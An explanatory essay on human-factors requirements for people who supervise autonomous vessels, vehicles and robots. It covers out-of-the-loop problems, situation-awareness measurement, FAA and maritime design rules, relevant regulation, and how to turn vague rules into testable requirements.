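# Human-factors design requirements for autonomous systems and the gap in research on their operators

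## What operators of autonomous systems do and why it is difficult

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions for some time without human input, within stated limits. Survey ships, aircraft, spacecraft and taxis can all work this way. They still have operators, on board or at a distance, who supervise them, help them when they get stuck or can take over from them. Human factors researchers, who study how people and technical systems work together, became interested in such jobs decades ago, when automation in chemical plants and airliners first moved skilled controllers from controlling to monitoring.

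Operators do quite different kinds of work. For road vehicles, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving. In monitoring, the operator follows the data that a vehicle sends back, without influencing its motion. In remote assistance, the operator gives the vehicle information or permission. For example, when the vehicle's software cannot classify something on the road ahead, the operator looks at the camera picture and replies that it is a shadow, and the vehicle drives on by itself. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates from afar in real time.

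Shi and colleagues split the driving software's work into sensing, planning and acting, and distinguish assisting from driving by where the human input enters. If the vehicle uses the input to sense or plan, the person is assisting, because the vehicle still executes the move. If the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators, the person is driving. The equipment on the desk does not determine which of these a person is doing, so somebody could turn a steering wheel to show the vehicle a way round an object and still only be assisting. Shi and colleagues do not treat monitoring as a separate job because, they argue, nobody can monitor effectively without knowing what to look for and how to react.

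Germany added an assistance role, the technical supervisor, to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. A vehicle that reaches the limits of its abilities must bring itself into a low-risk state and notify the supervisor, who then approves a manoeuvre the vehicle has proposed or suggests another. The vehicle must check the suggestion and may refuse it if it would endanger someone. The supervisor can also switch the vehicle off, and must investigate why it went into the low-risk state. Generally, the supervisor need not watch continuously, but Shi and colleagues identify an exception. An assistant who reports that a path is clear may lead the vehicle to ignore an object it had detected, weakening the vehicle's own collision avoidance, so the assistant must watch continuously for that stretch.

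For autonomous vessels, monitoring is an even larger part of the operator's job. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes "autonomy operators" who monitor the vessels' condition and the surrounding traffic, and step in as a backup.

Automation and autonomy differ in degree. A device that holds a ship's heading automates one task, whereas an autonomous ship handles many tasks in a wide range of conditions. In *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Mica Endsley (2018) calls these qualities a wide span of control and high robustness. Both automation and autonomy can leave a person monitoring a machine that usually works without help, so forty-year-old research on automation is still relevant to autonomous systems.

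### Supervisory control and situation awareness

The usual name for this way of working is supervisory control: setting goals for a machine, monitoring it and stepping in, instead of controlling it continuously. Take an invented case, the example fleet. Six uncrewed vessels survey the seabed off a coast, and one supervisor ashore looks after all of them during a 12-hour shift. She assigns each vessel an area, follows its progress and intervenes when something goes wrong. (Whether six is too many for one person is a question in its own right.)

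To intervene well, the operator needs situation awareness. Endsley's 1988 definition, reproduced in slides from her company, SA Technologies, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. Suppose vessel 4 slows from five knots to three.

- At level 1, perception, the supervisor notices that the speed has dropped.
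- At level 2, comprehension, she understands that the vessel is losing thrust and has not merely slowed down for traffic.
- At level 3, projection, she works out that in twenty minutes it will still be lying across the route of a ferry.

Each level depends on the one before, but the operator can read the speed correctly and still not work out what it means for the approaching ferry. A display that shows speed in large, clear digits would not help her with that second step.

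### How an operator drops out of the loop

People who have been watching a system instead of controlling it are slower and worse at detecting problems and recovering from them. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It develops in steps, which the example fleet can illustrate.

The shift begins with passive monitoring. The vessels follow their lines, and the supervisor takes in information but has nothing to decide. Her vigilance then falls. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, draws on laboratory studies of watchkeeping to conclude that even a highly motivated person can stay vigilant for only about half an hour when watching a source on which very little happens. After many trouble-free hours, the supervisor also trusts the system more, which gives her another reason to look elsewhere.

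The supervisor has also lost the feedback a helmsman gets from the boat's response to every movement of the wheel, and has only what the display shows. Worse, automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, an effect Bainbridge called camouflage. If a thruster on vessel 4 weakens, the controller gives it more power, and the track on the chart stays straight until there is no more power to give. The supervisor therefore detects the fault late, perhaps when the vessel has already begun to drift.

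Recovery is then poor for two reasons. First, she has no current picture of the vessel's state, and building one takes time. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Second, her handling skills have faded. An operator out of practice tends to overshoot and correct, and then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from her own commands. Saghafian and colleagues cite a much shorter recovery time from a review of research on automated driving, about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking control. The two figures need not conflict, because turning one's attention back to a road takes less time than reconstructing the recent history of a chemical plant. A fleet supervisor could face either demand, depending on the failure.

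Accident records are consistent with this account. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious difficulty understanding what the automation was doing and interacting with it correctly. This count cannot show how often pilots cope with such difficulties, because it excludes flights on which they did.

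### Bainbridge's argument

The usual starting point is still a short 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

1. Designers automate partly because they regard human operators as unreliable.
2. They cannot automate everything, so the operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, along with the duty to notice failures and take over.
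3. Taking over requires practised manual skill, working knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state.
4. People acquire and keep these by controlling the process, which automation has stopped them from doing.
5. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the operator then needs more skill than average, and less workload.

Automation therefore leaves the operator with a job that only someone in continuous control could do properly. Bainbridge also argues that a person cannot verify a computer's decisions in real time if the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster. The operator can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is odd to rely on human judgement to check it.

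The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is also the one an employer can do something about. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. She notes that frequent alarms keep a plant's operators in practice anyway. She therefore calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which seldom need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. The second premise is weaker wherever stopping is cheap and simple, since a machine can then shut itself down. A survey vessel can often just stop in open water, but not in a shipping lane.

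Her paper does not measure how much skill or awareness operators lose, and some of its evidence is anecdotal. For example, she writes that one plant needed managers present at night to keep the operators from switching to manual control. The half-hour limit may not apply to every control room, because it concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, and six vessels in coastal traffic may well provide more events than that.

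In a recent reply, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Hollnagel and Dekker dispute the first premise. They object that the discipline itself treats variation in human performance as a liability to be eliminated or controlled through training, procedures, design and automation. They regard that variation as an indispensable asset, without which few of those remedies would work. Bainbridge had already made part of this point when she found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. The objection has some force for display design, because a screen that allows only the responses its designers foresaw removes part of the reason for having a person there.

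### The automation conundrum

In 2017 Endsley generalised the problem as the automation conundrum, which holds that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, she defines "more" as automation of more functions, for longer periods, at higher levels, or over longer sequences of tasks.

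Operators give less attention to a machine they have come to trust, and they are less engaged when it makes the decisions. They need both attention and engagement to maintain the awareness that a good takeover depends on. So each improvement in the machine makes operators less able to take over in the cases it still cannot handle.

The conclusion is about how well operators perform when needed, and does not imply that better automation makes a system more dangerous overall. As an invented example, suppose the fleet supervisor has to rescue a vessel once in ten shifts and fails one time in ten, which gives ten failed rescues per 1,000 shifts. Better software then cuts the need to once in 100 shifts, but the supervisor is less alert and fails three times in ten, which gives three failed rescues per 1,000 shifts. The fleet is safer because it has less than a third as many failed rescues, even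 though the supervisor is three times as likely to fail at each one.

The comparison can still reverse if the remaining emergencies are the severe ones. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* mentions Christopher Wickens's "lumberjack effect", in which automation may improve routine performance but lead to more catastrophic outcomes in the non-routine situations it handles badly. The conundrum does not include rates, so it cannot be used to determine which case applies to a given fleet. In *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator*, a 2016 press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Endsley limits the conundrum to systems that need human oversight and intervention to perform successfully. It would not apply to a vessel that could handle every failure as well as a person could.

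*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) offers designers the human-autonomy system oversight model and accompanying design guidelines. The model brings together research on awareness, monitoring, trust and out-of-the-loop performance and connects it to design choices. Some of these choices concern the interface. Others concern how person and machine share the work: the level of automation, whether that level adapts as conditions change, and the granularity of control, meaning whether the supervisor commands single headings or assigns the machine a whole survey area.

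Bainbridge's paper explains why the job is hard and suggests remedies one at a time. The model adds to this by organizing the remedies by what they affect. Making a change of state conspicuous on the screen helps supervisors direct their attention. Asking them to choose between two routes keeps them engaged but adds to their workload. The model doesn't predict the size of these effects. It gives designers reason to expect that a higher level of automation will reduce engagement, but not by how much, so someone has to test any particular display experimentally.

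### Counting errors and measuring awareness

The best-known figure in this field comes from a 1996 study in which Debra Jones and Endsley used accounts of past incidents to sort errors of situation awareness in aviation by level. *Cognitive States Matter*, a paper on design guidelines for smart vehicles, reports that about 76% of these errors were failures of perception, or level 1. The rest were failures to understand the situation or to project how it would develop.

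Level 1 errors include cases in which the equipment did not present the information clearly, as well as distraction, high workload and omission, so the finding does not prove that pilots do not pay attention. The percentage is a share of awareness errors, not of accidents. Oury and Ritter (2021), in *Building Better Interfaces for Remote Autonomous Systems*, describe the finding as one about the causes of air disasters, which is a much stronger claim.

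Coding of this kind can show where failures cluster among the cases that reached the analysts, and so what a designer should suspect first, but not how often operators missed the same cue without consequence. Bainbridge warned that people report some types of error more readily than others and may disagree about their origin. An analyst who knows the outcome will also find the overlooked cue more obvious than it was. Errors of perception can mask later ones, because a pilot who never saw a warning had no chance to misinterpret it. The split also doesn't carry over neatly to other work. In anaesthesia, according to *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology*, perception errors are again the largest group, at 42%, though the two percentages may not be shares of the same thing. I don't expect a control room ashore to match either field.

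There is no good reason to expect a control room ashore to match either.

Asking operators how aware they felt does not solve these difficulties. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which self-ratings of awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. It also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the car's Autopilot improved their situation awareness and 45% reported that they had become more complacent.

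Endsley's alternative is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions at all three levels. In the example fleet, the experimenter might ask which vessels are off their lines, why vessel 4 is slow, and which vessel will need the participant's attention first in the next twenty minutes. The experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's record. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, questioned air traffic controllers about their awareness during a passive task similar to a fleet supervisor's.

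In a simulation, every participant can face the same traffic and the same fault, so an experimenter can compare two displays directly without waiting for an accident. However, stopping the simulation to ask questions interrupts the work and may teach people what to look at next time. The questions also test memory, and a supervisor who knows where to find vessel 4's speed may sensibly not memorize it. During long quiet shifts, most randomly timed stops will fall when nothing is happening, so the experimenter has to place some of them around the rare events without letting the participant learn the pattern.

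## Who has proposed design rules, and what force they have

Designers need guidance before there are displays for researchers to compare in a simulator. Since the 1990s, regulators, research organisations and individual researchers have given them plenty. Most of it is advice, but some becomes binding when a customer writes it into a contract, and a small part is law.

### The main rule sets

Charles Billings, who studied flight-deck automation at NASA, argued in the 1990s for human-centred automation, which designers choose because it supports the person doing the job, not because the technology is available. His ideas reached air traffic control through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs US air traffic control. The FAA published a human factors design guide in 1996 and turned it into a standard in 2003. The standard's chapter *Automation* opens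 with three rules that cite Billings.

- Rule 3.1.1 lists the minimum that an automated system should do. It should keep users informed of its mode, intent, function and output, report its own failures, and warn users who select a potentially unsafe mode. It should also stay out of the way of manual work and let users override it.
- Under rule 3.1.2, an automated system shall not remove the user from command.
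- Under rule 3.1.3, designers shall automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or human performance.

According to the FAA's *Introduction*, the standard's opening chapter, the writers deleted every rule they could not trace to a published source. That source need not be an experiment. The automation chapter cites only Billings for the rule about command, which it justifies on the grounds that the user is responsible for the task and that automation can fail. Experiments can inform this argument about accountability but not settle it. Rule 3.7.5, which limits pure monitoring to 20 minutes at a time, does cite laboratory work. But that work fits the rule only loosely, because the explanatory note describes lapses among people who were also doing other tasks, while the rule concerns people who only monitor.

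Ahlstrom (2016) renumbered the three rules for the current edition of the *Human Factors Design Standard*. In *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021), the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, drafted a replacement for the whole automation chapter. The draft drops the rule about command and breaks up the list of minimum requirements. It makes reporting failures a requirement, whereas the old text made it a recommendation in one place and a requirement in another. The phrase about mode, intent, function and output remains only in a note that defines mode awareness.

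Cardosi and colleagues also weakened the third rule to a recommendation to automate only where this improves performance by supporting users' tasks. They dropped the condition about involvement and awareness. There is a good case for dropping it, since automating a function nearly always reduces somebody's involvement in it, and the old rule, taken literally, would have forbidden most automation. But without the condition, a designer can sacrifice some of the operator's awareness for a gain in performance and still comply. A separate recommendation to give users an active role partly makes up for this. The FAA does not appear to have adopted the draft, since its web page for Ahlstrom's standard still gave the 2016 edition in August 2026.

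Two additions in the draft come from Endsley's 2017 guidelines for autonomous systems in general, which draw on several decades of research on automation. The first is that operators should be able to observe what the system is doing. The second is that they should be able to understand why and what it will do next, which is the usual meaning of transparency.

McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) wrote the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. They observe that plenty of design guidance exists but that developers rarely use it when they build operational systems. They surveyed the literature and wrote general requirements for machines ranging from autonomous vehicles to software assistants, grouped under ten themes. These include observability, predictability and directability (the operator's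 ability to redirect the machine's activities and priorities).

The guide also has a method for adapting the general requirements to a particular system. A human factors specialist interviews at least three to five people in each role, for about 90 minutes each, then analyses the notes and rewrites the requirements to suit the system. The method works best where experienced operators already exist. The firm behind the example fleet might find nobody who has supervised six survey vessels at once. It would then have to interview people who have handled one vessel at a time, and they may not know what problems arise with six.

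In Britain, the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, a professional body, issued principles for highly automated systems in 2022. The principles closest to the example fleet are maritime. For *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, Saghafian, Park and colleagues (2025) read 26 papers in full and kept the eight that reported empirical research, considered human factors principles and concerned ships. They sorted the principles in those papers by scale, from one person's workload and awareness, through teams and interfaces, to the organisation and its surroundings. The result is more a summary of what researchers have studied than a checklist for designers.

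One of the eight studies raises a difficulty for the older rules. Participants monitored six cargo ships from shore using ordinary bridge instruments that had not been adapted to the new setting, and their awareness suffered and their decisions slowed. The FAA chapter recommends keeping changes to users' methods and skills to a minimum. Moving a ship's familiar radar screen into an office would satisfy that recommendation but could still serve the supervisor badly.

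The table compares four of these texts on six points. In the two FAA columns, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Point | FAA, 2003 text | Cardosi and colleagues, 2021 draft | McDermott and colleagues, themes | Saghafian and colleagues, maritime review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity and intent | Should keep users informed of both | Should let users see what it is doing, why, and what comes next | Observability and predictability | Transparency, within limits |
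| Mode | Should make mode and status clear | Should make the current mode highly salient; shall indicate changes | No separate theme | No separate principle |
| Override | Shall leave the user in command; should allow override | Shall provide override for critical controls | People must be able to stop, redirect or override | Support for recovering from errors |
| Failure | Shall make failures obvious | Shall report failure or degradation | Users need to know when performance has degraded | Support for preventing errors |
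| Active role | Shall give users meaningful tasks | Should give users meaningful tasks | No separate theme | Keep operators engaged |
| Amount of information | Should use the simplest design that suits the task | Decision aids should show only what is essential | Simple, understandable presentation | Avoid overloading the operator |

The four columns have much in common, but this is weaker support than four independent findings would be. Many of the 2021 draft's rules come from the older FAA text and from Endsley, and MITRE's team drew on published literature that probably included many of the same studies.

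### Advice, contract terms and law

The difference between "shall" and "should" matters only to people bound by the document. The FAA standard applies to systems that the FAA itself will manage, operate or maintain. It binds suppliers of air traffic control equipment through the terms of a purchase, but it places no duty on airlines or shipowners. The FAA also made it a standard because of purchasing. The agency explains that its 1996 guide lacked the weight of a standard, so FAA specifications commonly cited a military standard instead.

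Binding rules exist for the cockpits of crewed aircraft, but designers have to search for them. According to the Volpe Center, human factors material is spread across federal regulations, technical standard orders, advisory circulars and industry standards. Many of these documents are several hundred pages long, and only a few of those pages concern human factors.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, the most discussed law on overseeing machines, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, by Saghafian and colleagues, summarises what effective oversight requires. The operator needs information about the system's capabilities and limitations, and must be able to detect and deal with problems, avoid relying on the system too much, and stop or modify its operation. A display would therefore have to show limits and anomalies and offer a way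 to stop the machine. The summary gives no time limit or acceptable error rate.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and postponed them to later fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS's summary, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which are stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics. AI built into products under the safety laws in section A of Annex I has until 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

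Most autonomous vehicles fall outside both groups. The Act as adopted in 2024 lists marine equipment, motor vehicles and civil aircraft in section B of Annex I, where Article 14 does not apply directly. EU lawmakers must take Article 14's requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors. Article 14 therefore might not govern the example fleet's control room in 2027 or 2028.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, binds the department's own programmes. Its 2023 edition calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on system status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. These requirements address the display more directly than the EU's do, but "readily" is no easier to measure than the EU's term "effective".

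The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code on autonomous vessels in May 2026, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111*. The US Coast Guard (2026) notes that the code took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory text for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. Survey vessels can count as cargo ships because SOLAS, the safety treaty that the code supplements, defines a cargo ship as any ship that is not a passenger ship. Whether the code covers the example fleet therefore depends on the vessels' tonnage, and small uncrewed survey vessels would fall below the threshold.

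The IMO's MASS Code stresses human oversight and the integration of remote operations centres, and leaves the master with overall responsibility even when ashore, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. Marine Link reported that the draft had chapters on alert management and remote operations. The code is goal-based, setting results but not the means of achieving them, so it is unlikely to prescribe a screen design. The IMO expects a mandatory version to enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*. Until then, national authorities may consider the existing training and watchkeeping standards for seafarers when they assign roles in a remote operations centre.

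BSI, the British national standards body, publishes a guide for road vehicles called *Human factors for remote operation of vehicles* (Flex 1887). It concerns people who assist a vehicle or take over the driving without being on board. BSI lists workstation design and the selection, training and continuing competence of operators among the subjects of the second version, *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (2025). Companies are not legally required to follow the guide.

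Germany's rules on the technical supervisor are binding, and they describe the job more concretely than most of these texts. They define the supervisor's duties, and a designer can infer some of the display from them. A supervisor who must approve a manoeuvre needs to see it, and investigating why a vehicle stopped requires a record of what happened beforehand.

### Why most of the rules cannot be tested as written

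Suppose a rule requires a designer to keep the user informed of the operating mode but does not define "informed". The designer prints the mode in small grey letters in a corner of the screen and declares the rule met. An evaluator objects that none of the supervisors noticed when the mode changed. The rule does not specify whether the display only had to present the information or the supervisors had to take it in. If they had to take it in, the rule also does not specify how quickly they must do so or how often they may miss it.

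The FAA chapter uses "shall" rather than "should", but its requirement that designers make failures "unambiguously obvious" raises the same questions. It also requires realistic tests with representative users to ensure that new automation does not compromise operators' performance. But it gives no baseline, so the result could depend on whether an evaluator compares the new system with the old one, with manual control or with a fixed target.

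The rules are vague because the FAA wrote them to fit many different systems. It expects each project to convert them into specific ones, a process it calls tailoring. In its example, a project might turn a rule that menus should keep navigation to a minimum into an exact order for the items in one menu. A universal time limit for noticing a mode change would be too strict for some machines and dangerously lax for others. General wording does no harm as long as everybody treats the rule as a starting point. The FAA also warns that following the standard cannot guarantee a good design, and that even a carefully designed system needs testing with representative users.

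A few rules contain numbers, but these don't always make clear whether a system complies. Under the 2021 draft, decision aids should offer a recommendation if it is at least 70% reliable. That could mean that the aid catches 70% of real problems or that 70% of its recommendations are right, and the same aid can pass on the first reading and fail on the second. The 20-minute limit is also ambiguous. The example fleet's 12-hour shift clearly breaks it if the supervisor only watches. If she also answers the radio and fills in a log, someone has to decide whether she is still "purely" monitoring.

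The same draft's requirement for immediate feedback to commands is a better example. According to a note, people perceive a 200-millisecond delay as immediate, so an engineer can measure the delay and determine whether the display passes.

### From a rule to a requirement

To make the rule about modes measurable, a designer has to specify an event, a response, a time limit, a success rate and the people to test. For the example fleet, the event could be a mode change that the supervisor did not command, such as a vessel switching from following its survey line to returning home. The supervisor's response could be to identify the vessel and its new mode.

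The time limit should come from the danger. Suppose a vessel travels at five knots, about 154 metres a minute, along a line 300 metres from a prohibited area. If it changes mode and turns towards the area, it will arrive in just under two minutes. Allow the supervisor 30 seconds to decide and send a stop command, and the vessel 40 seconds to come to rest. That leaves about 47 seconds in which to notice the change, and a cautious designer might set the limit at 30. The requirement could then read as follows, with all its numbers purely illustrative:

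> When one of six vessels changes mode without a command from the supervisor, the supervisor shall correctly identify the vessel and its new mode within 30 seconds in at least 95% of cases. Participants shall be qualified fleet supervisors who took no part in designing the display, and each shall work a simulated 12-hour shift.

A design can fail this. The grey letters in the corner probably would.

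Showing with 95% confidence that a design succeeds at least 95% of the time takes 59 successes in 59 independent trials. If the true success rate were only 95%, the probability of *n* successes in *n* trials would be 0.95 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. With one miss, the evaluator needs 93 trials. Even a display with a true success rate of 99% would get through 59 trials without a miss only about 55% of the time, so designers have to aim well above the stated rate or run a larger test.

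The trials must also be independent. Showing 59 mode changes to a single supervisor would mainly measure that supervisor's ability. With one change per person per shift, the test needs 59 supervisors and 708 hours in the simulator. Ten changes per shift would take far less simulator time, but supervisors would soon come to expect them and would no longer face the long, uneventful watch that makes changes easy to miss. The requirement should therefore also fix how often the event occurs during the test. Most projects will have to compromise, and they should record how.

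Testing a requirement of this kind covers the display, the training and the person together, so a failure does not show which of them to fix. Designers therefore also need requirements on the display alone, such as that the new mode must appear within one second of the change, always in the same place on the screen. An engineer can check this in an afternoon without recruiting anybody. The check cannot show that a supervisor will notice the change, so the test with people is still needed.

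An operator can notice the mode without understanding it, so comprehension and projection need their own requirements. An evaluator could check these with questions like those used in SAGAT.

### When rules conflict

Following one design rule can mean breaking another. The 2021 draft recommends that systems be transparent about what they are doing, why, and what they will do next, and that decision aids present only the information essential to the immediate task. For a fleet of six vessels, fully explaining every vessel's plan would meet the first recommendation but almost certainly violate the second.

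The draft proposes giving a short explanation first and more detail when the user asks for it. This works well for a supervisor who already suspects a problem, but less well for one who doesn't and so never asks. Failures to perceive the relevant cue formed the largest group in the counts of awareness errors, so the short explanation has to include whatever would prompt the supervisor to ask for more. However, in one simulator experiment covered by the maritime review, extra layers of explanation improved awareness but sometimes left people passive in their decisions. Saghafian and colleagues conclude that models for balancing too little explanation against too much remain underdeveloped.

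Another conflict arises because the older rules assume a different job. The FAA chapter forbids automation that takes significant attention away from the user's primary task, and counts monitoring the automation as one such distraction. That makes sense for an air traffic controller, whose primary task is managing traffic, but the fleet supervisor's primary task is monitoring the automation. For her, the rule needs a narrower meaning, perhaps that attending to one vessel must not cause her to neglect the other five.

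Rules about authority conflict with each other and with the law. Rule 3.1.2 keeps the user in command without exception. A later recommendation in the same chapter lets the automation veto a user's action when the user has too little time to decide. German law goes further and lets a vehicle refuse a technical supervisor's dangerous suggestion. A display cannot resolve these conflicts, but it can show the operator that the machine has refused. The 2021 draft requires such a notice when a system rejects a mode the user has selected.

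None of these sets ranks its rules in a way that would decide such cases. The FAA's distinction between requirements and recommendations gives a rough order of priority, but the conflicting rules on information are both recommendations. Otherwise the FAA relies on human factors experts, users, vendors and programme managers to tailor the rules together and decide which will bring the most benefit overall, but it gives them no method for resolving disagreements. The advice on alarms comes closer to a method, since it has designers weigh missed events against false alarms and consider how rare the event is.

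A measurable requirement gives them a way to test their disagreement. The designer can build two versions of the display, one with full explanations and one with short ones, and test both against the 30-second limit. If only one version passes, the designer can use that one. If both pass, the designer can choose the one whose users better predict what each vessel will do next. If neither passes, the supervisor may have too many vessels, which rearranging the screen will not solve.

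## From the operator's tasks to the information a display must carry

Before a project can compare two displays in a simulator, somebody has to decide what information to put on them. A screen that gives every value the machine measures its own box is nearly useless to an operator in a hurry. A survey vessel, for example, might report hundreds of values, from battery voltage to hull temperature.

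Endsley and her colleagues developed goal-directed task analysis to find out what a person needs to know to do a job. An analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals rather than their equipment, and breaks each goal into the decisions it involves. The analyst writes each decision as a question and lists the information that would answer it, sorted into perception, comprehension and projection. Other operators then check the list for gaps.

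The analysis does not fix the order of the operator's tasks, which suits supervisory jobs because events largely determine that order. Sorting the information by level also helps the designer see what information the machine's data do not provide, since sensors mostly supply data for perception.

### Keeping six vessels clear of other traffic

For the example fleet, take the goal of keeping the vessels clear of other traffic. It involves at least three decisions.

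| Decision | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will another ship come too close? | Position, course and speed of both; age of each position | How near they will pass, against the safe distance | When and where they will be closest |
| Will the survey vessel deal with it alone? | Whether it has detected the ship; its mode; the manoeuvre it plans | Which of the two must give way | Whether the manoeuvre leaves enough room, or leads towards a third ship |
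| Should the supervisor step in, and by when? | State of the radio link; whether survey gear is in the water | Which commands the vessel can carry out now | The last moment at which a command would still work |

The entry on giving way shows why the analyst has to talk to mariners. If a ferry approaches from the right, the collision rules normally require the survey vessel to give way. But if survey work restricts the vessel's ability to turn and the vessel displays the correct signals, the ferry must keep clear. The supervisor therefore has to know which signals the vessel is showing, and a software engineer could easily leave that off the list.

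The comprehension and projection entries usually need some calculation. Suppose vessel 4 is heading north at 5 knots, and a ferry 3 nautical miles to the east and 1.2 to the north is heading west at 15 knots. If **r** is the ferry's position relative to the vessel and **v** is its relative velocity, they are closest at time *t* = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**), provided neither changes course or speed. Here **r** is (3, 1.2) and **v** is (−15, −5), so *t* is 51/250 of an hour, a little over 12 minutes, and the ferry will pass about 350 metres away. Nobody can do this mentally for six vessels with several ships around each, so the display should show the time and distance of closest approach.

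Suppose the ferry's position is current because a receiver ashore picks it up directly, but vessel 4's is a minute old because its radio link is slow. In that minute vessel 4 has moved about 154 metres further north, and the true passing distance is about 205 metres, but the screen still shows 350. The age of a position belongs on the list because it can change the supervisor's decision. Hull temperature is left off because it has no bearing on that decision, at least for this goal.

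For each vessel, the list then comes down to four items:

- how close the nearest ship will come, and when
- what the vessel plans to do about it, or a warning that it has not detected the ship
- how long the supervisor has left to step in
- a warning when the data are too old to support the other three.

The display can leave out everything else in the table until she asks for it. She must be able to call it up easily, though, because the calculation assumes that both ships will hold their course, which is wrong if one of them is a ferry about to turn into harbour.

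### The Water Detection System

Oury and Ritter work through a much larger example, drafted mainly by an engineer at the defence company L3Harris. In this invented mission, a robot called the Water Detection System spends ten years searching Mars for water. It runs itself most of the time. Operators on Earth monitor it along with dozens of other systems, send it commands and deal with what it cannot handle. (The example ignores the signal delay between the planets, since most operations centres do not face one.)

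The design documents describe a dim room staffed by about 15 operators by day and about 10 by night, in 12-hour shifts. The night operators are mostly former enlisted personnel in their early twenties, while the day shift tends to know the systems better and can handle slightly harder faults. Scientists decide where the robot goes. They use the same interface but want the water data, whereas the operators mostly need to know whether anything is wrong. Supervisors, engineers, funders and the astronauts who assemble the robot have their own needs.

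Other documents set out the robot's components, a typical day, some likely problems and the operators' six tasks:

1. review the system periodically
2. respond to alarms after each update
3. make sure that the robot's reports arrive on time
4. keep it supplied with commands
5. answer requests for information
6. deal with alarms from the other systems in the room.

Oury and Ritter break each task into steps, and a designer can often derive display content from those steps. In the sample day the robot transmits at 08:20 and 22:40, so for more than 14 hours the operators have only old information about it. To handle a missing report, an operator compares the current time with the time the report was due, allows a margin of error, checks the log for the file, and works out whom to call. The display therefore needs the time of the last report, the time the next is due, and the permitted margin.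 None of these is a measurement of the robot, so a designer who started from its sensors would probably miss them.

The example also shows how an overview screen can hide a second fault. A fault on the robot might take engineers several days to fix, and the overview marks the system as degraded the whole time. If a second fault occurs, the overview looks the same. Oury and Ritter rate this risk as low, but in their appendix the second fault is overheating equipment that may catch fire. Operators need to see both the system's current state and what has changed since they last acknowledged it.

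Oury and Ritter open their list of design principles with three general ones. Designers should not assume that users resemble them, which is why the documents describe the night shift's education. Every design choice also involves a tradeoff. Larger text leaves room for less information, and pressing operators for speed makes them less accurate. Finally, designers should create and test several versions. The evidence for this comes from research by Steven Dow, in which people built cradles to protect a falling egg. Groups that made and tested more designs could drop their eggs from greater heights. Oury and Ritter expect the same of other design work. They may be right, but a display that hides a rare fault can pass repeated tests, so its designers may not get the immediate feedback that a broken egg gives.

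Because the mission is invented, the example can only illustrate how such documents fit together, not whether they lead to better displays. Oury and Ritter recommend putting effort where the risk to the project is greatest, and they accept that a team may get the machinery working first and return to the interface later. Colours and menus can reasonably wait, but it is dangerous to delay deciding what information the display must carry, because it can show only what the machine senses and sends. Nobody will visit the robot for maintenance during its ten years on Mars, so any sensor the operators need must be on board at launch.

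### Asking people who have done similar work

Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, studied what supervisors of military autonomous systems would need. The US Defense Department expected one person to manage several vehicles and missions, although running a single vehicle then took two or three people. In 2012 Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed aircraft and boats, in four groups, using what they learned from each group to prepare for the next.

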